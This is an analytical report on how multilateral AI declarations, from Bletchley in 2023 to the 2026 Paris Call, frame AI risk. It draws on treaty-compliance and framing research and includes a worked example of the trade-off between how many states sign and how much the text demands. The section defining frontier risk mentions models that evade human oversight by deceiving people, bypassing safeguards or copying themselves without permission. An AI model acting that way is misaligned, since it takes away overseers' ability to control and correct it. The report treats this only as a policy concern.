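# How Multilateral Declarations Frame AI Risk, and What Each Coalition Gains

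## What the declarations are and the four ways they describe AI risk

A multilateral declaration is a text that several governments adopt or endorse together and that creates no legal duty for any of them. Governments have issued a series of these on artificial intelligence since November 2023, beginning at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each ended with a statement. The United Nations General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. In the autumn of 2026, two smaller groups of leaders published texts outside the summit series.

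The declarations describe different problems with AI. Some focus on models that could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Others focus on some countries' lack of computing power or the electricity that AI consumes. The choice of problem affects who signs, because a government that would refuse a text on one of these subjects may readily sign a text on another.

### Declarations, treaties and UN resolutions

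Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States could therefore in principle call a text a declaration and still make it a treaty, if they intended it to be binding. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) lists four tests from the Vienna Conventions, which govern treaties. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and the text must be in writing. The AI declarations are in writing, but their signatories did not intend to create legal duties. One of them, the Paris Call of November 2026, would also fail the second test, because company chief executives signed it alongside heads of government.

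Joining a treaty also requires consent to be bound, which a declaration does not. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, distinguishes this consent, which each state gives by a formal act such as definitive signature or ratification, from adoption, when negotiators settle a treaty's form and content. A government that ignores a declaration breaks a political promise but does not break the law.

A declaration's promises may still carry weight. The UN thesaurus entry for *Declarations* describes acts that lack the binding force of a legal norm but "materialize a commitment of will" by whoever issues them. Lawyers are still working on the vocabulary. A United Nations report for the International Law Commission, the body of jurists that helps to codify international law, has separate entries for "non-legally binding" and "agreement".

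A General Assembly resolution on a subject like AI is also a recommendation, so its legal force is close to that of a declaration, but the procedure differs. One state introduces a draft, other states co-sponsor it, and the whole Assembly then adopts or rejects it. An adopted text is issued in the Assembly's name. The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists its sponsors on the first page, with any changes to the list to appear in the record of the meeting, according to a footnote. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days after the date on the draft, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. In July, it also adopted the Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international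 cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote.

When the UN adopts a resolution without a vote, the result doesn't show which states actively supported it and which merely kept quiet, so it would be a mistake to count every UN member as a signatory. Co-sponsorship is a better sign of active support, although sponsoring a popular text takes little commitment. ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* that the Chinese resolution had over 140 sponsors.

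### Signing, endorsing and being on the list

The summit hosts used different words for support. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the countries "represented", the February 2025 Paris statement lists "signatory countries" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* lists those "endorsing" it (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). None of these words changes the legal position. Department of Justice Canada notes that states do not normally sign declarations, so a signature on an AI declaration is a public gesture of support, not the kind of signature that can bind a state to a treaty. For all of these texts, a signatory is a state or organisation on the list of supporters.

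Signatories can be individuals or states. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists individual leaders, and Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister. The lists also grow, so a count of signatories means little without a date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. For the Paris Call, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on the day of signing, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine a day later.

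### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could be comparably dangerous. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the systems it covers change over time. A system at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it three years later, and a declaration about frontier AI also applies to systems that did not exist when it was drafted.

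Few organisations build frontier AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, writes that "frontier AI developers" usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though other American firms and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also develop frontier models. Most governments that sign declarations on frontier AI therefore have no frontier developer of their own to regulate, so a strict text burdens them less than it does the United States or China.

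Frontier risk is severe harm from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of human control. Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 gave the clearest early account of both, in one of three texts that the Australian Department of Industry published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying themselves without permission.

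This definition of frontier risk is narrower than some others. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, divides risks at the frontier into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The narrower definition covers severe misuse and one kind of malfunction, loss of control. It leaves out ordinary errors and systemic risks, so a biased hiring tool or a data centre that uses a lot of electricity can do real harm without posing a frontier risk.

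### Four framings

A text frames AI risk through the problem it names, the parties it holds responsible, and the remedy it proposes. Four framings account for most of what governments have jointly written about AI since 2023.

In the catastrophic-risk framing, the problem is severe or irreversible harm from frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and holds frontier developers chiefly responsible. Its proposed remedies are safety testing, evaluations and a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The Call for Control, which Norway and Finland led in September 2026, identifies the same problem and responsible party but goes further on remedies. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

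In a security framing, the problem is a threat to states and infrastructure, either from hostile use of AI or from insecure AI systems. Attackers cause the harm, so the duty to prevent it falls on governments and on the companies whose models an attacker could exploit. The remedies, such as incident reports, rapid alerts and tests of how well safeguards hold, come largely from cybersecurity. The Paris Call singles out "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and mentions loss of control in the same sentence. The security and catastrophic-risk framings overlap a good deal, since a model that helps to make a biological weapon fits both. They still differ, because some security threats, such as an AI-assisted break-in at a ministry, are not catastrophic, and a model that escapes its developer's control could cause a catastrophe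 with no attacker involved.

Inclusion framing is about unequal access to AI, to its benefits and to the negotiations where governments set its rules. In the first operative paragraph of the American resolution, the General Assembly "resolves to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". It asks member states, especially those with money and technology, to help developing countries with training, funding, infrastructure and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the technology's owner decline. China's resolution has the same aim and is entirely about it, as its title suggests. JURIST, in *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), described its particular purpose as raising technological capabilities in developing countries.

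Signatories who use this framing can describe an inequality without saying who is responsible for it or who holds the larger share. The New Delhi signatories opened with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. But as Nolan (2026) observed in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, they sidestepped the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few economies and companies.

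The sustainability framing covers both AI's energy use and environmental impact and its contribution to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030 in areas such as poverty, health and climate. Drafters usually don't separate the two. "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" was one of the priorities in the February 2025 Paris statement. Responsibility is spread thinly across governments, developers and the firms that run AI systems. The remedies are mostly measurement and efficiency. In Paris the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, and in New Delhi they stressed energy-efficient systems.

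Most texts mix framings. The Bletchley Declaration has passages on the digital divide and on help for developing countries. In Seoul the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and their ministers added a paragraph on low-power chips and data centres. Even the short Call for Control has a clause against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A speech can also frame risk differently from the text it introduces. The American representative who introduced the March 2024 resolution referred to existential challenges from AI, but the draft mainly lists risks to development, equality, human rights and reliable information, and puts accidents and malicious actors last. The Assembly also limited that resolution to non-military AI, which excludes much of what a defence ministry would mean by security.

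### The main texts

The table's last column is therefore a judgement about emphasis. It gives the problem that governments linked to most of what they said they would do, and adds a second framing if it is too prominent to omit. Summit texts are listed by the date of the summit.

| Text | Host or sponsor | Date | Main framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Catastrophic risk |
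| UN resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | 21 March 2024 | Inclusion, with sustainability |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Catastrophic risk, with inclusion |
| UN resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building | China | 1 July 2024 | Inclusion |
| Paris 2025 statement | France | 10–11 February 2025 | Inclusion and sustainability |
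| New Delhi Declaration | India | 18–19 February 2026 | Inclusion |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Norway and Finland | 21 September 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France | 9 November 2026 | Security and catastrophic risk |

Two Paris texts are easy to confuse. The Paris 2025 statement closed the AI Action Summit, and its full title is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Paris Call came 21 months later from a separate meeting. The French presidency, which hosted that meeting, gives the English title on its page as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Dutch government calls it the "Paris Declaration" and the Canadian government a "joint declaration". The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, uses the single word *sécurité*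 for both safety and security, so it does not distinguish the two as the English title does.

The two texts also differ in focus. The signatories of the official 2025 summit text included a paragraph on trust and safety that praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but they proposed nothing in it on frontier models, which are the main subject of the Paris Call. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies judged that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the summit's official documents, which is slightly too strong given that paragraph.

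### The question and the evidence

The central question is whether broad nonbinding statements increase attention to frontier risk or dilute it. Breadth is the number and variety of states that sign a text. Depth is how much more those states must do to follow the text than they would have done anyway. Dilution is a loss of attention to frontier risk, or of action on it, caused by widening a text's subject or membership. The case for breadth is that states drawn in by inclusion or sustainability will stay to discuss frontier risk, and that rules for a technology that crosses borders will eventually need those states. The case against is that each new signatory brings a subject of its own and a reason to weaken the wording, until frontier risk is one item among many.

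No single kind of evidence decides between these. Theory and experience with nonbinding agreements in other fields can explain why weak wording attracts signatures, but AI may differ from those cases. The published texts show what governments were willing to sign. Signature records show which governments accepted which wording, but not why others didn't sign. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris 2025 statement, for different reasons.

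Drafts could show what negotiators traded away, but few are public, and those tend to be late versions. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to EU delegations three days before the Paris summit, with only "a minor update in the title". The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised New Delhi draft, also went to delegations, eight days before that summit opened.

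Case studies of the coalitions can trace what each group of backers gained. Whether signatories later did what a declaration called for is stronger evidence than their signatures, but a government may have planned the same step anyway. Measures of attention, such as the share of an agenda or text that deals with frontier risk, are the most directly relevant. But attention also changes with events such as the release of a more capable model, so researchers need some comparison before crediting a declaration with a rise or fall after a summit.

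## Why weaker wording attracts more signatures, in theory and in other fields

A government deciding whether to sign a declaration weighs the burdens the text would impose against the benefits of signing. Weaker wording reduces the burdens, because officials have less to change at home and critics have less to hold the government to. It reduces the benefits much less, because a minister who signs a vague text still appears in the photograph, avoids the awkwardness of staying out and keeps a place at the next meeting. Some governments will therefore sign a weak version of a text but refuse a strong one. Scholars of international agreements disagree about whether the extra signatures make up for the lost content, and whether a group of states has to choose between the two at all.

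### Compliance and depth

By the early 1990s, some political scientists and international lawyers had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment. They concluded that breaches were mainly administrative problems, which advice, money and better reporting could solve. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that high compliance could not support this conclusion, because states choose which treaties to make.

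"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares optimists about treaty compliance to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may simply have picked easier music. Governments likewise seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high compliance rate may only show that they asked little of one another.

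Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to compare treaties by depth. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so the researchers proposed using either the situation at signing or the trend in the years before as a rough baseline. Both are hard to apply to AI. If the leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, a government that promises to support such tests has promised very little, and the developers' practice may change within months of the signature.

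Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement in a model where two states each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to equal cuts. Either state can gain for a while by keeping its tariff high as the other cuts, and the only deterrent is that the other will then suspend the agreement for some time. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, the threat of a two-period suspension protects a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

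This reasoning applies when each state does best by cheating while the others comply, but not to pure coordination, such as agreeing on a common format for AI incident reports, where a state that uses a different format mostly inconveniences itself. A promise to hold back a powerful model until it has passed safety tests is closer to the tariff case, since a country whose companies release first could profit from the others' restraint. On this account, governments that make such a promise without a way to enforce it will either make sure it requires little of them or break it.

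The article's historical cases mostly fit its argument. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each raise their total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both had planned. Governments around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. In trade, governments took on steadily harder obligations and also made the penalties more automatic. The agreements that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War look like exceptions because they were deep but had no enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitated to count them because the baseline for judging their depth came from a Soviet system that was collapsing.

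They also suggested that a group might achieve more by admitting only states that would rarely want to break the rules, which could explain why many of the deepest agreements have few members. But they said they did not know whether governments must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community around it.

### When states may take on different duties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later turned the suggestion into a formal model, which Gilligan (2004) critiqued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* In a simplified version, eleven states are ordered by how much pollution they would like to allow, from least to most, and the members vote on a single limit. The state in the middle decides the result. If all eleven join, the limit is the one the sixth state prefers. If only the five greenest join, it is the much stricter limit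 the third state prefers. The agreed limit therefore loosens as more reluctant states join.

Gilligan showed that this result depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same limit. In his alternative model, one state proposes a package with a separate target for each member. A heavy polluter can then join with a lenient target, and the others have no reason to relax theirs, because the polluter wants to protect its own emissions and would welcome cuts by everyone else.

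In his numerical example, the treaty with more members also makes deeper cuts. Without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to 2.182, while one that leaves out the fifth state reduces it only to 3.465. Part of the difference comes from the fifth state, which goes on emitting 2 units. But the other four also cut less, because they no longer get a reduction from the fifth in return, and their combined emissions are 1.465 instead of about 0.84.

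Two of the assumptions behind this result fit declarations badly. Gilligan assumed that any invited state could block the treaty by refusing it, a limitation he acknowledged. This keeps the fifth state from staying out and still enjoying the cleaner water, as it would prefer to do. A government cannot block an AI declaration by refusing to sign, and the Paris 2025 statement went ahead without the United States and the United Kingdom. Gilligan also assumed that states punish a cheat by going back to their old emissions, but the signatories of a declaration have agreed on no penalty.

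It is less clear whether the assumption of identical duties fits declarations. All signatories accept the same words, which resembles the single limit in the earlier model, but those words can require very different things of different states. A promise of mandatory testing, for example, requires almost nothing of a state with no frontier developer. Drafters can also write unequal duties on purpose, as the sponsors of the American UN resolution did in its requests to richer countries.

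Later research suggests that the trade-off is more conditional. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) calls the supposed dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. A text can be demanding on one dimension and relaxed on another. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) argues that the trade-off holds when a large group of states negotiates its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ so much, but should disappear in follow-up agreements. If AI diplomacy works the same way, broad participation should require giving up the most depth in the earliest declarations.

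A smaller group could also do better over time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* contrasts narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived with broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. In its model, a coalition that starts small can still grow large, so a host that begins with a few committed states may attract many more later.

### A worked example

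In this example with invented figures, five states, A to E, are discussing a declaration on testing frontier models. Each state will sign any text up to its maximum depth, which is 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 6 for D and 9 for E. All signatories must sign the same wording. If they do what they promised, the depth of the text multiplied by the number of signatories roughly measures the total extra effort it produces.

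The table also shows two totals that multiply depth by the signatories' combined share of frontier AI development, on the view that a promise about frontier models matters more when it comes from a country that builds them. In one, the most reluctant state, A, does 80 percent of the world's frontier development and the others do 5 percent each. In the other, E does 80 percent and the others do 5 percent each.

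| Depth of the text | States that sign | Depth × signatories | Weighted total, A holds 80% | Weighted total, E holds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 8 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 9 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| 6 | D, E | 12 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 9 | E | 9 | 0.45 | 7.2 |

When all states count equally, the best text is the intermediate one, with depth 6 and two signatories. When A does most of the frontier development, the shallow text that everybody signs is best, because A, whose behaviour matters most, would not sign anything stronger. If E does most of it instead, the deepest text is best, even though only E signs. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to a text's value unless one also knows where frontier development takes place and how willing those governments are to accept stronger wording.

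One more calculation illustrates Gilligan's point. If each state could sign up to its own limit, the unweighted total would be 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 21, compared with 12 for the best common text. With A holding 80 percent of the weight, the weighted total would be 1.8, compared with 1.0.

Suppose the drafters add an inclusion clause, under which richer signatories pay for training and computing power in poorer ones. State C wants this enough to raise its limit on testing from 3 to 6. A text of depth 6 then has three signatories and a total of 18, up from 12. C accepts deeper testing in exchange for unrelated help. Negotiators call this issue linkage, and it is the main theoretical reason to think a broader subject can strengthen a declaration on frontier risk.

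The exchange may achieve less than the drafters hope. State E may have to pay for the training and lower its own limit to 5 in response, in which case the best text has depth 5 and a total of 15. The gain also depends on which state the clause persuades. When A holds 80 percent of development, persuading C raises the weighted total at depth 6 from 0.6 to 0.9, still less than the shallow text achieves with A's signature. Persuading A to accept a depth of 2 would achieve far more, because all five states would then sign and the weighted total would double to 2.0. But A already has the models and the computing power, so it is the state least likely to want the clause. Finally, the drafters have to deepen the testing language as well. If they only add the inclusion clause, they get a longer text and perhaps more signatures, but no more testing.

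### Why governments choose soft law

Soft law usually means agreements that fall short of full legal force. Scholars divide legal force into three parts: whether the parties are legally obliged, how precisely the wording defines what they must do, and whether they have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret the agreement or settle disputes. Governments can weaken each part separately. The drafters of AI declarations have given up legal obligation and courts, but they still decide how precise to be. For example, a promise to test every model above a stated size before release would be quite specific even if it were nonbinding.

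Governments have legitimate reasons to prefer soft instruments. They can negotiate them faster, usually without parliamentary ratification, and they give up less control over their own laws. States with different interests can also compromise on wording with less risk than in a binding agreement, where a judge might later decide what the words mean. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) adds that states use soft law to limit the losses that follow when somebody breaks a rule, and when they are unsure whether current rules will suit future conditions.

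Uncertainty about the future is an especially good reason for weaker wording on AI. A treaty that set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The Bletchley Declaration's relative definition of frontier AI avoids that problem, though a precise technical limit would have been a firmer commitment.

Observers can therefore infer little about a government's motive from its choice of a nonbinding declaration. A government that is alarmed about frontier risk may choose one because a treaty would take ten years, while a government that wants no limits on its companies may choose one because it can ignore it. To tell them apart, observers have to look at how precise a text each government was willing to accept and what it did afterwards.

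### How a frame directs attention

The theories of depth treat a declaration as a list of duties, so a text with weak duties should do little good or harm. Research on framing gives a reason to care about the wording even when the duties are empty. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and trying to make them more noticeable. A frame can include a moral judgement as well as a problem, its causes and its remedies.

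Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they described the identical programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent did. The description determined which facts people noticed.

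Entman stressed that a frame also draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. In his account of the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, politicians and reporters argued over two remedies, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, so it got little publicity and few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A declaration on the benefits of AI might work similarly. If ministers arrive at a summit to discuss access to computing power, an official who wants to talk about loss of control has to change the subject before making the case.

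The comparison has limits because Entman wrote mainly about news audiences, who often know little about the issue, while diplomats negotiate the text line by line and know what is missing from it. Framing effects are therefore more plausible among the journalists, legislators and officials who read a declaration after it is finished than among its negotiators. Entman also warned that a frame's presence in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone.

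Security is an unusually powerful frame. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security matter is itself a political act. The speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state, and therefore claims a right to exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of ordinary politics. Buzan and his colleagues called this process securitisation and generally regarded it as a failure of normal politics.

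For AI, a successful security framing could bring in ministries with large budgets and the power to act quickly, but it could also bring secrecy and distrust between states that would need to share test results. A government might sign a text on dangerous misuse with its allies and refuse to discuss the details with a rival that has its own frontier models. Security framing may therefore produce stronger commitments within a small group while losing the wide participation that an agreement on a global technology would eventually need.

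### Three predictions

These theories lead to three different expectations about what broad declarations do to the attention that governments pay to frontier risk.

The displacement prediction is that broad texts take attention away from frontier risk, because ministers and their staff have to divide the same hours among more topics. If so, frontier risk's share of agendas, budgets and follow-up work should fall after a forum widens its subject, and fall more than in forums that stayed narrow.

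According to the stepping-stone prediction, broad texts lead to stronger ones because officials learn about frontier models at the meetings and their governments later accept duties they would have refused at the start. If so, states that signed early broad texts should later support stricter measures more often than similar states that did not sign.

The third possibility is that the declarations have no effect, and events determine how much attention frontier risk gets. Attention would rise after the release of a startling model or a serious accident and fall after an election or an economic scare, in signatory and non-signatory countries alike. Governments would write stronger texts when they were already more worried.

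A sequence of texts alone cannot show which of these predictions is right, so the useful comparisons are with governments that didn't sign and forums that didn't widen. Each prediction could also hold in some cases. For example, a small country might learn a lot from a summit whose agenda had moved away from frontier risk.

### Measured effects of treaties

Governments have been making agreements in other fields long enough for researchers to measure the effects. The first systematic review of the measured effects of treaties appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those gave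 enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The evaluations measured outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, so the researchers converted them all to z-statistics, a common scale that relates an estimated effect to its margin of error. They then compared six fields. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. The researchers found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour.

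Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. That is bad news for AI declarations, whose remedies are mostly information sharing and progress reports. The finding also agrees with the theoretical argument Downs and colleagues made 26 years earlier.

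Poirier and Hoffman also report that effects tended to shrink as the negotiating forum grew, and they suggest that large groups gradually weaken a text to accommodate everyone. In the interview with Nautilus, Poirier said that groups of fewer than five or so countries were more successful. This is the most direct evidence from other fields that broader agreements achieve less, but it is only suggestive. The effect of a forum's size is hard to separate from that of its subject, since governments tend to negotiate human rights in the UN and economic matters elsewhere. The World Trade Organization, one of the bodies that the brief associates with effective treaties, also has more than 160 members.

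Studies found larger effects when they measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes behaviour, through contact between governments, public attention and peer pressure. The result is encouraging for declarations, which are negotiated and signed and lack only the legal stages that seemed to add little. But the same pattern would appear if governments sign treaties at about the time they have decided to change course anyway. A study that begins on the day of signing cannot easily rule out this selection problem, which also arose with the school orchestras.

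The review applies only partly to AI. It covers only treaties that were meant to bind, so it doesn't measure the effects of nonbinding texts. A finding of no measurable effect also covers treaties that researchers have barely studied. And the review measured real-world outcomes, such as pollution or repression, whereas the first question about an AI declaration is whether it changed what governments pay attention to, which it could do without making frontier models any safer.

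### Empty promises on human rights

Human rights treaties are the clearest case of states signing commitments with few consequences. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) reports that 191 states had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child by 2001, and even the least popular of the six main treaties, the Convention against Torture, had 124. As membership grew over the decades, the share of governments that repressed their citizens also rose, then levelled off. Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had joined all six by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

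Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999, focusing on murder, torture, disappearance and detention without charge. They argue that human rights treaties had two opposite effects. Because the monitoring bodies could not enforce the treaties, governments could ratify them for show, and sometimes a state that had just ratified looked respectable enough that outsiders found it harder to press for more. But the treaties also gave campaigners everywhere a standard to appeal to, and pressure from those campaigners did improve governments' behaviour. They call this combination a "paradox of empty promises", and their statistical results supported both effects.

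Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui were more pessimistic about the worst offenders. The subtitle of their follow-up article, *Justice Lost!* (2007), refers to the failure of human rights law "To Matter Where Needed Most". The equivalent worry about AI is that declarations might influence cautious governments with no frontier developers and leave reckless ones unchanged.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's study of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which resembles the AI declarations more closely than any treaty does. The Act was nonbinding, and 35 states signed it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. It included the acceptance of Europe's post-war borders that the Soviet government wanted and the language on human rights that Western governments wanted, along with sections on trade and science. According to Thomas, the communist governments' commitment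 to human rights was largely empty, but activists used it against those governments and helped bring about political change. Even the American negotiators had underestimated how much the text would matter in the long run.

Helsinki is the best precedent for a broad, nonbinding text having strong effects, but those effects depended on dissidents in Moscow and Prague being able to quote a specific promise and point to a specific prisoner. Campaigners on frontier risk can do something similar only if the signatories made a definite commitment, and a line about trustworthy AI gives them very little to quote. They also need evidence of a breach. The families of political prisoners knew who was in jail, but outsiders often can't see what happens inside an AI company before it releases a model.

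The analogy also fails because a government that tortures its citizens is breaking its own promise, whereas companies develop frontier AI. A government could act in good faith and still fail to control what its companies do. However, a handful of firms is much easier to watch than every police station in a country.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Supporters of starting with weak agreements often cite the ozone treaties. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on research and exchange information but setting no limit on any chemical. In September 1987 they followed it with the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. When the protocol took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent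 of world CFC consumption, according to Gilligan. The parties have since tightened it repeatedly, and the world has phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

The order of events fits the stepping-stone prediction and the prediction that events decide the outcome equally well. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Diplomats now had a reason to respond and a forum in which to do so. Because both the convention and the discovery happened, we can't tell from the ozone case what either would have led to alone.

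Scholars also disagree about how deep the Montreal Protocol was at first. In 1996, when much of the phase-out still lay ahead, Downs and colleagues noted that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They cited James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol had codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Gilligan treats the protocol as a case in which breadth and depth went together, since its members didn't all have to reach the same level. Developing countries with low consumption, for example, could delay their cuts by ten years. An AI agreement could easily copy that feature, with early duties for the few states that host frontier developers and later ones for everybody else.

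Other features would be harder to copy. CFCs were a minor product for their makers, and chemists could develop substitutes. Officials could measure CFC production in tonnes. The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Frontier models are the main business of the companies that build them, governments want them for economic and military reasons, and nobody has a similarly simple measure of their danger. The one real similarity is that a small number of producers account for most of the problem in both cases.

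The ozone case is also weaker support for broad declarations than it first appears. The Vienna Convention was shallow, but it addressed a single environmental problem, and fewer than thirty governments signed it. Nobody had tried to attract more of them by adding clauses on unequal access to technology or the energy that refrigerators consume. The case is evidence that a weak text on one subject can come before a strong text on the same subject. It does not show whether a weak text on many subjects can come before a strong text on one of them, for which the nearest precedent is Helsinki.

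## What the published texts say

The AI declarations cover many subjects, unlike the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with a single one. The published wording shows how much space governments gave frontier risk each time and what they promised to do about it.

For each text, the table below lists the harms the signatories named, whether they mentioned frontier AI, the operative verbs they used, who has to act, and any deadlines. The operative verbs determine how strongly signatories bind themselves. "Commit" and "resolve" are among the strongest. With "call for" and "encourage", signatories pass the task to someone else, and with "take note" they only acknowledge that something exists. The two main Seoul texts have separate rows because leaders agreed to one and ministers agreed to the other a day later.

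| Text | Harms named | Frontier AI | Main verbs | Who must act | Deadline or deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation; also bias and loss of privacy | Yes | Resolve, affirm, encourage | Frontier developers above all; governments | A research network; another meeting in 2024 |
| UN resolution 78/265 | Digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious actors | No | Resolve, call upon, encourage | Member states, with help for developing countries | None |
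| Seoul Declaration | None specific | In one sentence | Recognise, support, call for | Mainly governments | The next summit, in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Yes | Recognise, plan, commit | Governments and frontier developers | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| UN resolution 78/311 | Digital divides, algorithmic bias, other risks unspecified | No | Resolve, encourage, call upon | Richer states, UN agencies | A report by the Secretary-General at the Assembly's 80th session |
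| Paris 2025 statement | Digital divides, market concentration, energy use, risks to information integrity | No | Affirm, recognise, commend | Signatories in general | A public-interest AI platform; an energy observatory |
| New Delhi Declaration | Only AI's demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources | No | Recognise, take note | Participants, voluntarily | Voluntary charters, platforms and guides, without dates |
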